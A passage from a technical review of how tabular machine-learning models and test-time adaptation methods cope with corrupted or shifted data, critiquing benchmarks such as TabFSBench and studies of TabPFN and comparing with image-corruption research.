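Three draws are too few for column drop. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval from three draws extends 4.3 standard errors in each direction, which for column drop on HELOC is from 26.3 to 38.3. That range includes both the constant prediction's score of 30.1 and the intact score of 38.2. A standard error of 1.4 from three draws implies a standard deviation of about 2.4, so the tester would need about 24 draws to reduce the standard error to 0.5. The figure of 24 is rough because three draws give a poor estimate of the standard deviation.

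Drawing the random corruption more times does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from differences between trained networks or between tables. The standard error of 0.0 for Gaussian noise means only that the same network gets nearly the same score each time the noise is redrawn. A second network might score several points higher or lower.

An average over datasets can also mislead. Kim and colleagues report that AdapTable gains more than 10 points under every corruption, which is true of the average over the three datasets (10.2 to 13.6 points). On Voting alone, the change ranges from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 2.7. The large averages come from HELOC and Childhood Lead, where the unadapted model does little better than a constant prediction.

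### Why older adaptation methods helped images but not tables

Kim and colleagues found that older adaptation methods hardly improved on the unadapted model under any corruption. Such methods had brought large gains on corrupted images, so the researchers concluded that table corruptions differ from image corruptions.

Test-time adaptation can substantially improve accuracy on corrupted images. In an early example, *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2020) kept training a network on each incoming image by having it predict how far the image had been rotated. This improved accuracy by over 24 points on the three noise corruptions at the highest severity in CIFAR-10-C, which applies the corruptions of ImageNet-C to small photographs in 10 classes. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha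 Majumdar and Saha, 2026) tested three methods on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity. On noise, the methods gained 26 to 28 points, averaged over the five severities.

One of these methods, TENT, is also in Kim and colleagues' comparison. It works on a network's normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from the network's internal values, divide by a standard deviation, and then apply a learned scale and shift. TENT takes the mean and standard deviation from the current test batch instead of the training data. It then adjusts the scale and shift to reduce the entropy of the predictions,

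$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

which is highest when all classes have the same probability and zero when the model is certain. TENT therefore makes the model more confident, in the hope that its guesses are mostly right.

One possible explanation for their failure on tables is that the corruptions did little damage that adaptation could repair. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's tests, TENT raised accuracy by 25 points at severity 5, where the unadapted network was right 56% of the time, but by only 4 points at severity 1, where it was right 87% of the time. Each method also lowered accuracy in 6 or 7 of the 75 conditions, mostly mild changes such as slightly altered brightness. Noise on the Voting table lowered accuracy by at most 0.8 points, so even perfect adaptation to the noise could have recovered no more than that.

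The type of damage probably matters too. Guha Majumdar and Saha also tested a method that only recomputes the normalisation statistics. It gained an average of 12.2 points, against TENT's 13.3, so over 90% of TENT's gain seems to come from this step. Recomputing the statistics helps if corruption shifts the average or spread of a network's internal values in a similar way across a batch. Because random drop fills cells with marginal draws, it keeps each column's mean and spread close to their training values. Gaussian noise at 0.1 raises a column's variance by only 1%. Such a method therefore has little to correct in either case, and a dropped cell's original value is lost unless other columns reveal it.

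The settings are another possible cause. After tuning on a single small dataset, CMC, Kim and colleagues chose one update per batch for TENT, with a learning rate of 0.0001, and a reset to the original network after every batch. With the common Adam optimiser, such an update would change a scale of 1 to about 1.0001 or 0.9999. Guha Majumdar and Saha used Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 and no resets, so over the 50 batches of a test a parameter could move roughly 500 times as far. (The difference in batch size, 64 rows against 200 images, is probably less important, since TENT still gained 15 points on images in batches of 32.)

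TENT seems to have done nothing in the corruption tests. Its scores and those of EATA, a related method, equal the unadapted model's to the last published digit for all 18 combinations of dataset and corruption. On intact rows, however, TENT lowered the HELOC score from 38.2 to 33.2 and the Voting score from 77.3 to 74.9. Kim and colleagues describe only one configuration of TENT, so the reason for the difference is unclear. If TENT changed no predictions in the corruption tests, its scores there can't show whether adaptation works on corrupted tables.

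EATA may have been inactive for a different reason. It skips rows whose predictions have entropy above a cutoff, usually 40% of the maximum. With two classes, this excludes every prediction with less than about 92% confidence. Kim and colleagues found that networks are often much less confident than that on tabular data, so EATA may have had few rows to learn from. The filter had a similar effect on images, where EATA's accuracy differed by an average of only 0.09 points from that of recomputing the statistics alone.

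Kim and colleagues favour an explanation based on the cluster assumption, the idea that examples of the same class form groups inside the network, with few examples in between. If the assumption holds, making the model more confident moves the boundary between classes into the gap between groups. They plotted the networks' internal representations and found separate groups for handwritten digits stored as a table, but a mixture of classes for HELOC. They attribute the mixture to unrecorded factors that give similar rows different labels.

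But if the assumption failed, adaptation should lower scores. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), a study of medical and ordinary images, found that when groups merge inside a network, reducing entropy compresses them further until the model predicts a single class. TENT's lower scores on the intact tables fit this account, but its unchanged scores on the corrupted ones do not. Some other methods did lower scores under corruption. With Gaussian noise on Voting, SAR, a variant of TENT meant to be more stable, reduced the score from 76.6 to 67.2, and LAME reduced it to 39.4.

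This harm may come less from the tables than from label frequencies. According to *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), adaptation methods for images often get excellent results because the test conditions are mild, with a single type of shift and shuffled labels. When labels are imbalanced or their frequencies change over time, entropy minimisation can collapse to one class on images too. CIFAR-10-C has the same number of images in each class, whereas the tables have classes of unequal size whose frequencies differ between training and test data. The comparison therefore changes both the type of data and the label frequencies.

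The experiment gives fairly good evidence that some methods designed for images can harm predictions on shifted tables. It gives little evidence about corruption itself, because most of the possible damage was small or invisible and TENT was inactive. A more informative test would use a table with balanced classes and no natural shift, corrupt it until the model loses 20 points or more, and try several learning rates without resets. The handwritten digits in table form would be a good control, because if TENT failed there too, the likely cause would be the settings or the software.

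### What AdapTable corrects

AdapTable itself achieved large gains, but mostly not by repairing corruption. It first adjusts the confidence of each prediction with a small network trained for this purpose. Then it estimates how common each label is in the current batch, $p_t(y)$, and compares this with the training frequency, $p_s(y)$. If $\tilde{p}(y \mid x)$ is the adjusted prediction for a row, the final prediction is

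$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\tilde{p}(y \mid x) + \mathrm{norm}\!\left(\tilde{p}(y \mid x)\,\frac{p_t(y)}{p_s(y)}\right)\right]$$

where "norm" rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose 80% of a bank's past applicants repaid, but AdapTable estimates that only 50% of the current ones will. The model gives one current applicant a 65% chance of repaying. Multiplying each outcome's probability by the ratio of its estimated frequency to its past frequency gives 65 × 50/80 = 40.6 for repayment and 35 × 50/20 = 87.5 for default, which rescales to a 31.7% chance of repayment. The average of 65% and 31.7% is about 48%, so the prediction changes from repayment to default even if no cell is damaged.

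On HELOC, AdapTable raises macro F1 by 26.3 points on intact rows, 24.5 with Gaussian noise, 21.6 with random drop and 19.8 with column drop. The gain is therefore largest without any corruption. When Kim and colleagues replaced their confidence adjustment with Platt scaling, a much simpler standard method, AdapTable still scored 61.6 on intact HELOC rows, against 64.5 for the full version and 38.2 for the unadapted model. Both results suggest that most of the gain on HELOC comes from correcting the natural shift in label frequencies. On Voting, however, the version with Platt scaling scored 4 points below the unadapted model.

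AdapTable's adapted scores still fall when the rows are corrupted, from 64.5 to 53.0 on HELOC with random drop. Part of this fall may again come from a difference between networks, because Gaussian noise and the weaker uniform noise both appear to lower the score by about 7 points. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that AdapTable mainly addresses changes in label frequencies, and say its effectiveness against changes in the inputs, or in how outcomes depend on them, needs further study.

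For the bank, such a correction might help in a recession, when more applicants default. It could not restore an empty credit-history column, and it might do harm if the empty column made the model predict more defaults than usual, because AdapTable estimates the new label frequencies partly from the model's predictions.

### Later tests of adaptation on tables

Later work supports the finding that methods designed for images often fail on tables, but mainly under natural shifts. Zhou, Yu and colleagues tested several of them on six TableShift datasets and proposed a method for tables, FTAT. It corrects label frequencies, updates the network mainly on rows whose predictions agree with those of similar rows, and combines several learning rates. The table shows balanced accuracy for a multilayer perceptron:

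| Dataset | Unadapted | TENT | FTAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 58.3 | 58.2 | 63.6 |
| ANES (Voting) | 75.7 | 74.1 | 79.1 |
| Health insurance | 70.7 | 69.8 | 65.3 |
| ASSIST | 60.8 | 56.4 | 63.8 |
| Diabetes | 60.6 | 61.2 | 61.5 |
| Hypertension | 61.7 | 50.1 | 56.4 |

TENT is worse than no adaptation on five of the six datasets, although the difference on HELOC is negligible. On hypertension, its predictions are almost constant. TENT clearly changed the model's predictions here, so these results are better evidence against it than the AdapTable tests, where its scores did not change. FTAT improves balanced accuracy on four datasets but lowers it by more than 5 points on each of the other two, even though its plain accuracy rises on all six. Zhou, Yu and colleagues also report F1, but they seem to use macro F1 in some places and the F1 of a single class in others, so balanced accuracy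 is safer to compare.

FTAT's results also cast some doubt on the idea that only label frequencies matter. Without its label correction, FTAT still reached a balanced accuracy of 62.6 on HELOC, keeping 80% of its full gain over the unadapted model. The remaining method minimises entropy on selected rows, and this kind of method should fail if the cluster assumption does not hold at all. On the diabetes dataset, however, removing the label correction eliminated almost all of the gain. The HELOC result is also somewhat uncertain, because the unadapted model's balanced accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.6 points between repetitions.

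Other researchers now combine the two kinds of correction. He and Shi, in *Prior-free Tabular Test-time Adaptation*, estimate label frequencies without access to the training data and also align the network's internal features. They report better results than TENT, EATA, SAR, LAME and FTAT on most measures across five datasets with natural shifts. *Online Test-Time Adaptation in Tabular Data with Minimal High-Certainty Samples* corrects label frequencies first, then minimises entropy only on rows it classifies as reliable. *TabLog*, from the same year as AdapTable, instead adapts a set of logical rules. It reports results at least competitive with the best earlier methods, but Kim and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it works only with one special type of network.

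Label shift also affects tabular foundation models. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Label Shift in Tabular In-Context Learning via Test-Time Posterior Adjustment* that when label frequencies change, TabPFN often favours the most common class among its example rows. Their remedy, like AdapTable's, rescales the predicted probabilities.

*Fully Test-Time Adaptation for Feature Decrement in Tabular Data* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) is the work closest to column drop. It argues that existing adaptation methods can't deal with lost columns because they assume that training and test rows have the same columns. Its alternative is to have a language model suggest a typical value for each missing column from a description of the task, without using the training data. The bank could use this to fill an empty credit-history column with a plausible value, but giving every applicant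 the same value would not show which of them have a long history.

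## What the tests have found about different kinds of model

Most published tests leave the trained model unchanged and compare how much accuracy different kinds of model lose when the data is corrupted. Their rankings conflict. For example, XGBoost has one of the largest drops in accuracy when whole columns are filled with the mean, but one of the smallest when false values appear in unimportant columns.

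### TabFSBench and the relative gap

For TabFSBench, Cheng and colleagues trained 24 models on 12 complete tables, then removed columns from the test rows and filled the gaps with the training mean or the most frequent category. Four tables have two classes, four have three or four classes, and four have a numerical outcome. They range from 150 rows (Iris) to about 84,000. The models are three boosted tree libraries, 18 neural networks, the general language model Llama 3-8B, and two language models specialised in tables, TabLLM and UniPredict.

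The benchmark measures robustness by a relative gap:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{metric}_i - \text{metric}_0}{\text{metric}_0}$$

Here metric₀ is the score on intact rows and metricᵢ the score after *i* columns are gone. A fall in accuracy from 80% to 76% gives −5%. For regression the metric is the root mean squared error (RMSE), so a positive gap is a loss. These are the average results for nine of the models on the four two-class tables:

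| Model | Loss with 20% of columns removed | Loss with 40% removed | Rank on intact rows | Rank at 20% | Rank at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernNCA | 16.1% | 27.1% | 1 | 22 | 24 |
| CatBoost | 3.5% | 10.5% | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| XGBoost | 7.6% | 21.8% | 3 | 13 | 23 |
| TabPFN | 4.8% | 11.8% | 7 | 5 | 13 |
| SAINT | 1.6% | 4.2% | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| TabLLM | 2.2% | 4.2% | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 2.4% | 6.2% | 13 | 9 | 7 |
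| UniPredict | 1.9% | 3.8% | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| NODE | 0.9% | 3.1% | 22 | 23 | 20 |

NODE, a neural network that imitates decision trees, loses the least performance of all 24 models at 20% removal. But it ranks 22nd on intact rows and 23rd at 20% removal, where CatBoost loses nearly four times as much and ranks first.

The relative gap can make weak models look robust because their accuracy has little room to fall. Suppose the more common class makes up 55% of the rows, so always predicting that class is right 55% of the time. A model that falls from 88% to 84.9% has a gap of −3.5%, the same as CatBoost's, and one that falls from 58% to 57.5% has a gap of −0.9%, the same as NODE's. The weaker model looks much more robust, but it misclassifies 42.5% of the damaged rows, compared with 15.1% for the stronger one. It also loses a larger share of its advantage over the constant prediction, 17% compared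 with 9%.

The effect is stronger in regression. When all columns are gone, the RMSE of TabTransformer, another neural network, rises by only 0.6%. TabTransformer was therefore making little use of the columns, and it ranks 19th of 20 on intact rows. CatBoost's RMSE rises by 64% when 40% of the columns are gone, yet it still ranks first. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that NODE, TabTransformer and a third network, DANets, appear robust because they perform poorly on intact rows.

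They also average each model's rank over all tasks and six levels of removal, from 0 to 100%. UniPredict comes first with 2.9, ahead of TabLLM with 3.3 and CatBoost with 4.8. Splitting the classification ranks by level gives a different picture:

| Model | Published average rank | Classification, 0 to 40% removed | Classification, 60 to 100% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniPredict | 2.9 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
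| TabLLM | 3.3 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| CatBoost | 4.8 | 2.7 | 9.7 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 8.8 | 11.5 | 7.2 |
| TabPFN | 10.4 | 10.3 | 10.5 |
| XGBoost | 13.6 | 10.8 | 20.5 |

CatBoost is the best classifier as long as most columns remain. The two language models have the highest average scores only because the average gives a table with no columns left as much weight as an intact one.

Their results at 100% removal are also hard to explain. Iris has 50 flowers of each of three species, so a model that receives the same input for every flower can't classify more than about a third of them correctly. If UniPredict was right about 95% of intact Iris flowers, it must have lost 65% of that accuracy. But its average loss over the four multi-class tables is only 17.6%, so its losses on the other three would have to average less than 2%. Either UniPredict did badly on Iris even with the table intact,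 or it still received some information about the removed columns.

### Three conclusions from TabFSBench

Cheng and colleagues conclude that most models cope poorly with missing columns, and their figures support this. Removing 40% of the columns lowers accuracy on the two-class tables by between 3% and 27%. They also say that tree-based models are especially vulnerable. This is true of XGBoost and LightGBM, but less so of CatBoost, which loses about as much accuracy as TabPFN. In regression, the performance of these three tree-based models drops the most when 40% of the columns are removed, but they still rank first, third and fourth.

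They also conclude that the loss grows linearly with the relevance of the removed columns, based on a correlation of 0.74 between the loss and the summed correlations of the removed columns with the outcome. A straight line accounts for about 55% of the variation (0.74²). Part of this relationship arises because removing more columns increases the sum and usually the loss, whichever columns they are. Comparing sets of equal size would be a better test. In the experiments that come closest to this, which remove one column at a time, losses were larger for more relevant columns, and removing a column of little relevance sometimes improved the score.

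The remaining conclusion, that models that do well on intact rows also do well when columns are missing, holds for regression and multi-class tables but much less for two-class tables. Spearman's correlation between the published ranks on intact rows and at 40% removal is 0.97 for regression, 0.81 for the multi-class tables and 0.14 for the two-class tables. On the two-class tables, ModernNCA falls from first place to last and XGBoost from 3rd to 23rd. ModernNCA predicts from the most similar training rows. If a missing column is filled with the mean, those rows may be the ones with an average value in that column, whatever the applicant's true value was.

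This conclusion is about the score after damage. Cheng and colleagues also take it to mean that good models are more resilient, but by their own measure of robustness the opposite is true. On the two-class tables, the five models that score best on intact rows lose 3.5% to 16.1% at 20% removal, while the five that score worst lose 0.9% to 1.8%.

### Errors in the context of a foundation model

TabFSBench provides little evidence about current foundation models because it tested the 2023 version of TabPFN. According to *TabPFN-3*, that version handled only about a thousand rows of clean numerical data, and version 2 added support for categorical data, missing values and outliers.

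Papastergios and Gounaris tested version 2 in more than 10,000 runs on 67 classification datasets. They deleted values, rescaled numbers or swapped categories in up to 40% of the rows and about a fifth of the columns, and repeated every test with ten random seeds. In one set-up they damaged only the rows to predict, and in another they also damaged the labelled example rows in the context.

Errors in the context changed how TabPFN represented test rows, even those that contained no errors. The change grew with the share of damaged rows and made the classes somewhat harder to separate. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) suggests a reason. It found that TabPFN v2 predicts by taking a weighted vote of the context rows, with weights set by the network's attention mechanism. A wrong value in a context row can therefore change how much that row's label counts in predictions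 about other people.

If the bank used a foundation model and regularly added recent applications to its context, an empty credit-history column in those applications could change the predictions for applicants whose own records are complete. A boosted tree model trained before the fault doesn't have this weakness, because its prediction for an intact row doesn't depend on the other rows it receives.

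Of the error types tested, missing values generally distorted the representations least. Swapped categories did the most harm, but a clean context also helped most against them. A linear classifier could identify rows with wrongly scaled numbers almost perfectly, yet a clean context helped least with this error.

The study is limited because it scores a simple linear classifier trained on TabPFN's internal representations, not TabPFN's own predictions, and includes no other model. The harm was modest, with the classifier's average area under the ROC curve (AUC) over all test rows staying between about 0.91 and 0.94. But even the strongest setting damaged only about 8% of the cells.

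Papastergios and Gounaris also found that contexts of up to 5,000 clean rows gave results as good as larger ones did, and they suggest that cleaning a few rows may be enough. But the larger and smaller contexts probably come from different datasets, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if the bank cleaned more or fewer rows of the same table.

### Irrelevant columns, copies and wrong labels

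In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, James Hu and Mahdi Ghelichi of TD Bank tested TabPFN on artificial tables in which only two columns determine the outcome. With 1,500 training rows and six irrelevant columns, the AUC was 0.974. It stayed high when they widened the table to 512 columns, and when they replaced up to 128 of the irrelevant columns with nonlinear transformations of the two informative ones.

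The transformed columns changed what the model relied on, even though the AUC stayed stable. TabPFN spread its attention over them, and sometimes one of the two original columns fell out of the top two by attention. With eight transformed columns, one of the originals also fell out of the top two by SHAP value. The columns the bank would need to protect therefore changed, which the AUC alone would not show. Hu and Ghelichi did not remove any of the columns to test whether the transformed ones can replace the originals.

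The AUC also held up with 35% of the training labels reversed. This is less surprising than it sounds. If *p* is the true probability of the positive class and each label is reversed with probability *e*, the probability of a positive label becomes

$$e + (1-2e)\,p$$

When 35% of labels are reversed at random (*e* = 0.35), a row whose true probability of being positive is *p* is labelled positive with probability 0.35 + 0.3*p*. This still rises with *p*, so the best possible ranking of the rows is unchanged. The test labels must have been correct, because with balanced classes, reversing 35% of them as well would have reduced even an AUC of 0.974 to 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.974 = 0.64.

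These tests change the context and the test rows together, so they show how well TabPFN learns from poor data, but not what happens when data worsen after deployment. They also include no other model for comparison, and their task is fairly easy because two columns are strongly predictive. *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), which describes another foundation model, reports that this model and a version of TabPFN-2.5 were quite robust to wrong labels compared with tree-based models.

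*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* compared TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 real datasets, on intact rows and under eight perturbations. TabPFN was ahead in all nine conditions, although the confidence interval for the difference included zero in one of them. Since TabPFN was already ahead on intact rows, its lead under perturbation doesn't show that its performance fell less than XGBoost's.

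### False values in columns of little importance

In *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts* (2026), Perciballi, Fall and colleagues corrupted only the rows to predict and left the context intact. Their six datasets record the gut bacteria of 54 to 344 people each, and the task is to recognise a disease such as cirrhosis or diabetes. Each of the several hundred columns gives the share of one species, so every row adds up to 1, and most values are zero. They tested four foundation models (TabPFN, TabICL, TabDPT and ConTextTab), a random forest and XGBoost.

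They first identified between 1 and 55 informative species per dataset and exempted these from direct damage. To the others they applied three operations:

| Operation | What happens to the unprotected columns | Largest changes in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Feature removal | The most abundant species disappear, up to half of all columns | TabDPT loses 13 points on one dataset; XGBoost gains up to 11.6 on another |
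| Zero inflation | Low values become zero | ConTextTab loses up to 12.1 points; TabDPT gains up to 19.7 |
| Zero imputation | Zeros become non-zero values seen in the same column | TabDPT loses up to 32.1 points |

Feature removal generally did little harm. Zero imputation was far more damaging, and no model improved under it. Zero imputation is close to a marginal draw, but it draws only from the column's non-zero values. As a result, a species that a person doesn't carry appears at a level normal for someone who does.

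Perciballi and colleagues conclude that protecting the informative columns is not enough to keep a model stable, but their procedure doesn't fully protect those columns. After each operation, they rescale the row so that it adds up to 1. If the invented values double the row's total, an informative species recorded at 0.10 drops to 0.05. Part of the damage may therefore come from a scaling error in the columns meant to stay intact. That error could be large when most zeros are filled in.

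Of the four foundation models, zero imputation harmed TabDPT most, followed by TabICL and ConTextTab. TabPFN, the random forest and XGBoost had losses on fewer datasets. Perciballi and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, arguing that TabDPT was trained on real tables with many zeros, so filled-in rows no longer resemble its context, and that TabPFN was trained only on synthetic tables and so assumes no particular distribution.

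TabDPT's losses may also come from how it handles wide tables. It accepts at most 100 columns and compresses wider tables by combining columns, so false values in hundreds of unimportant columns can affect everything it receives. Its largest gain needs a caveat because it occurred on a dataset where TabDPT's AUC on intact rows was 57, barely above the 50 of random guessing.

The tables are small. In the dataset on inflammatory bowel disease, each test set contains only about five patients with the disease, so a single prediction can noticeably change the result.

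### A test with up to 70% of values missing

*Data Language Models* compares five methods on 15 datasets with scattered gaps in the test rows. SchemaLabs, the company behind the study, developed one of them, Schema-1. MIRRAMS is a neural network method designed for changes in missingness. These are the average AUCs:

| Share of values missing | XGBoost, gaps filled with the mean | XGBoost, gaps filled from similar rows | TabPFN-2.5 | MIRRAMS | Schema-1 |
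|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.924 | 0.924 | 0.934 | 0.931 | 0.942 |
| 30% | 0.845 | 0.863 | 0.887 | 0.905 | 0.921 |
| 70% | 0.642 | 0.689 | 0.754 | 0.812 | 0.882 |

Schema-1's score drops by 0.06 over the whole range, a third as much as TabPFN-2.5's. XGBoost's score drops the most, but the test doesn't use XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values, and the model was trained on data with no gaps.

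Schema-1's score on intact rows, like XGBoost's, fits poorly with the paper's main comparison on 18 datasets. Its average of 0.942 on the 15 datasets is slightly below its lowest score on any of those 18 (0.943), so the 15 can't all be among the 18.

Schema-1's high scores in the main comparison may partly reflect test rows in its training data. It scores 0.943 on a table of blood donors, where seven other systems score between 0.714 and 0.755, and 0.962 on a diabetes table, where the others score between 0.825 and 0.843. SchemaLabs excluded the benchmark tables by their identifiers from the pretraining data, which included 307,000 real datasets. But copies of public tables often circulate under other names, so this check could have missed some. If it did, the model could remain accurate with most of a row missing because it was trained on the complete row.

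Corruption tests are not yet a standard part of reports on new foundation models. *Xiaomi-TabLDM*, for example, measures its model's accuracy on ordinary test rows from four collections of tables.

### Exposure in training as a rival explanation

A model may rank high in a corruption test because it is generally robust, or because its developers trained it on the same corruption. For tables, the second explanation is often plausible. For example, the swap noise that Uçar and colleagues add to training rows is nearly the same as random drop with marginal draws. In their experiments on handwritten digits in table form, swap noise during training improved accuracy on intact digits, so developers have a reason to use it even if they don't care about damaged data.

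Two well-known methods for training networks without labels, VIME and SCARF, both replace some of the cells in a row. VIME trains a network to restore the original row and identify which cells have changed. SCARF trains it to give a row and its partly replaced copy similar representations. A random-drop test of either network therefore repeats a corruption used in its training.

Foundation models differ in their exposure to missing values. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* points out that the synthetic tables used to pretrain TabPFN v2 contain missing values, outliers and uninformative columns. This may explain why AUC stayed flat in that study and why Papastergios and Gounaris found that missing values distort TabPFN's representations least. TabPFN-3 also receives a marker for each missing cell. In TabICLv2, Qu and colleagues instead fill missing values with the mean, and they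 say that adding markers or pretraining with missing values might help but remains unexplored.

The ranking in *Data Language Models* fits this explanation too. XGBoost, trained on data without gaps, ranks last, and TabPFN-2.5 ranks just above it. The top two are a method designed for missing values and a model that takes the pattern of gaps as an input. The ranking alone doesn't show whether foundation models cope better with missing values or whether XGBoost would catch up with the same preparation.

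Image researchers faced the same problem after new ways of altering training images greatly improved scores on ImageNet-C. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie found in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) that such training helped most when the alterations resembled the test corruptions. Much of the improvement disappeared when they tested on new corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C.

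A tester can check for exposure in tables by giving the models equal preparation and adding a corruption that none of them has trained on. Here is an example with invented losses in percentage points:

| Model | Column arrives empty | Column arrives in the wrong unit |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, trained on complete rows | 12 | 10 |
| XGBoost, trained with 20% of values missing | 5 | 10 |
| Foundation model, pretrained with missing values | 4 | 11 |

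Most of the apparent difference in robustness between the foundation model and XGBoost seems to be a difference in training. When a column is empty, the foundation model leads the unprepared XGBoost model by 8 points, but equal preparation reduces that lead to 1 point. In the test with the wrong unit, the foundation model has no lead.

The held-out corruption must differ from the training corruptions in its effect, not only in name. Moving every value in a column down by one row, for example, amounts to a marginal draw if the rows are in random order. Severity also matters, because a model trained with 20% of the cells missing may still fail at 60%. When a model's training data are secret, a tester can only choose operations that are unlikely to have been in them, such as multiplying a column by 12 or swapping two columns.

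### What the studies agree on and what depends on the replacement rule

Across the studies, the table matters as much as the model. Information spread over many columns helps only if enough of those columns remain. In the larger of the two cirrhosis datasets, where Perciballi and colleagues protected 55 informative species, most models stayed stable under all three operations. In the inflammatory bowel disease dataset, they protected only three species, and all models lost accuracy as more columns were removed.

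The tests also suggest that false values do more harm than missing ones. Replacing a feature's values with zero was worse than removing the feature, and swapping categories distorted TabPFN's representations more than leaving gaps did. When Cheng and colleagues compared replacement rules, all six models did worse with random values than with the mean. Nothing marks a plausible but wrong value as an error, so the model has no basis for relying more on the other columns.

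The studies disagree about boosted trees. What XGBoost received in place of the original values differs between them:

| Study | What XGBoost received | Result for XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | The mean in whole columns, after training on complete rows | One of the largest losses among 24 models |
| *Data Language Models* | The mean or a value from similar rows in scattered cells, after training on complete rows | The largest loss among five methods |
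| Gardner and colleagues | A missing marker, after training with missing values | Losses similar to or larger than TABULA-8B's, but higher accuracy |
| Perciballi and colleagues | False values in columns of little importance | One of the smallest losses among six models |

The pattern makes sense because a tree that never splits on a column isn't affected by changes to it, so false values in unimportant columns do little harm. If the corruption affects a column that many trees split on near the top, every row whose value was replaced with the mean takes the same branch at those splits. Neither result describes a general property of boosted trees. The datasets also differ, so the replacement rule is probably not the only cause of the disagreement.

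The published procedure for feature removal in the microbiome study deletes columns without specifying what replaces them. A random forest fitted to the full table still needs a value for each one. Filling them with zeros would describe a person who carries none of the most common bacteria, while using the mean would describe someone with average levels. The small losses under feature removal could have been different with the other choice.

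## Whether corruption scores predict performance under real shifts

A corruption test would be more useful if models that perform well on artificially corrupted data also performed well under natural shifts, such as data from a new year or region. Researchers have measured how far this is true of image models. Tabular data adds a difficulty, because most corruptions leave the labels unchanged, while many natural shifts affect them.

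### The record for images

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. These included 38 corruptions and several natural shifts, such as video frames and ImageNetV2, a test set collected by repeating the process used for the original.

A model that falls from 90% to 76% under a shift loses more than one that falls from 80% to 75%, yet it remains the more accurate of the two. To separate robustness from accuracy, Taori and colleagues fitted a curve β to 78 ordinary models. The curve predicts a model's accuracy under the shift from its accuracy on the standard test. Whatever the model achieves beyond that is its effective robustness:

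$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

If the curve predicts 70% for a model that reaches 75%, its effective robustness is 5 points. Taori and colleagues then checked whether models that resist corruptions also have high effective robustness on natural shifts:

| Natural shift | Correlation with robustness to corruptions |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs) | 0.24 |
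| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | −0.01 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (video frames) | 0.61 |
| YTBB-Robust (video frames) | 0.52 |

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" concludes that synthetic robustness predicts natural robustness weakly at best. This seems right for the two sets of photographs, though on ImageNetV2 there was little robustness to predict. The curve relating ImageNet accuracy to ImageNetV2 accuracy fits the ordinary models almost perfectly, and the best of the highly accurate models beat it by only about 2 points. The correlations for video are not negligible. Video frames often contain motion blur and compression, which ImageNet-C also simulates, and training a network on JPEG-compressed images raised its accuracy on YTBB-Robust by 6.3 points.

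Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, reached a partly opposite conclusion. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and tested ten networks on them and on the four synthetic blurs of ImageNet-C. The networks ranked almost the same on both, with a rank correlation of about 0.94. (One network's four blur errors do not match their published average, but leaving that network out hardly changes the result.) Accuracy on clean images doesn't explain the agreement, since the network with the lowest error on both kinds of blur was slightly worse than the baseline on clean images.

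The size of the improvement carried over less well than the ranking. That network reduced the baseline's error from 65% to 45% on synthetic blur, but only from 58.7% to 51.7% on real blur.

Hendrycks and colleagues also trained networks to recognise types of shop from street photographs taken in North America. The error rose from 27.2% to 56.7% when the networks were tested on French shops. DeepAugment, a training method that had lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 60.4, raised the French error slightly, to 59.1%. So performance on synthetic blur predicted performance on real blur, but greater resistance to corruption did not improve performance in a different country.

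More recent work on street scenes points the same way. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested models that assign every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian. Across models, the average score on 15 synthetic corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with the score on photographs taken at night and in fog, rain or snow. Individual conditions differed widely:

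| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Scores on synthetic frost track performance in real fog better than scores on synthetic fog do, so a corruption's name doesn't reliably indicate which real conditions its scores predict. The low figure for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes images lighter.

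Agnihotri and colleagues answer the question in their title with a fairly confident yes. But they compare raw scores, and better models tend to score higher on everything. The partial correlation shows how much this could matter. If *c* is the score on corrupted data, *s* the score under the natural shift and *a* the score on clean data, it is

$$r_{cs\cdot a} = \frac{r_{cs} - r_{ca}\,r_{sa}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ca}^2)(1-r_{sa}^2)}}$$

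If both scores had a correlation of 0.87 with clean accuracy, controlling for clean accuracy would reduce the correlation between them from 0.759 to about 0.01, and the corruption test would add almost nothing to an ordinary test. If both had a correlation of only 0.5 with clean accuracy, the correlation between them would fall to 0.68.

### What a corruption can change in a table

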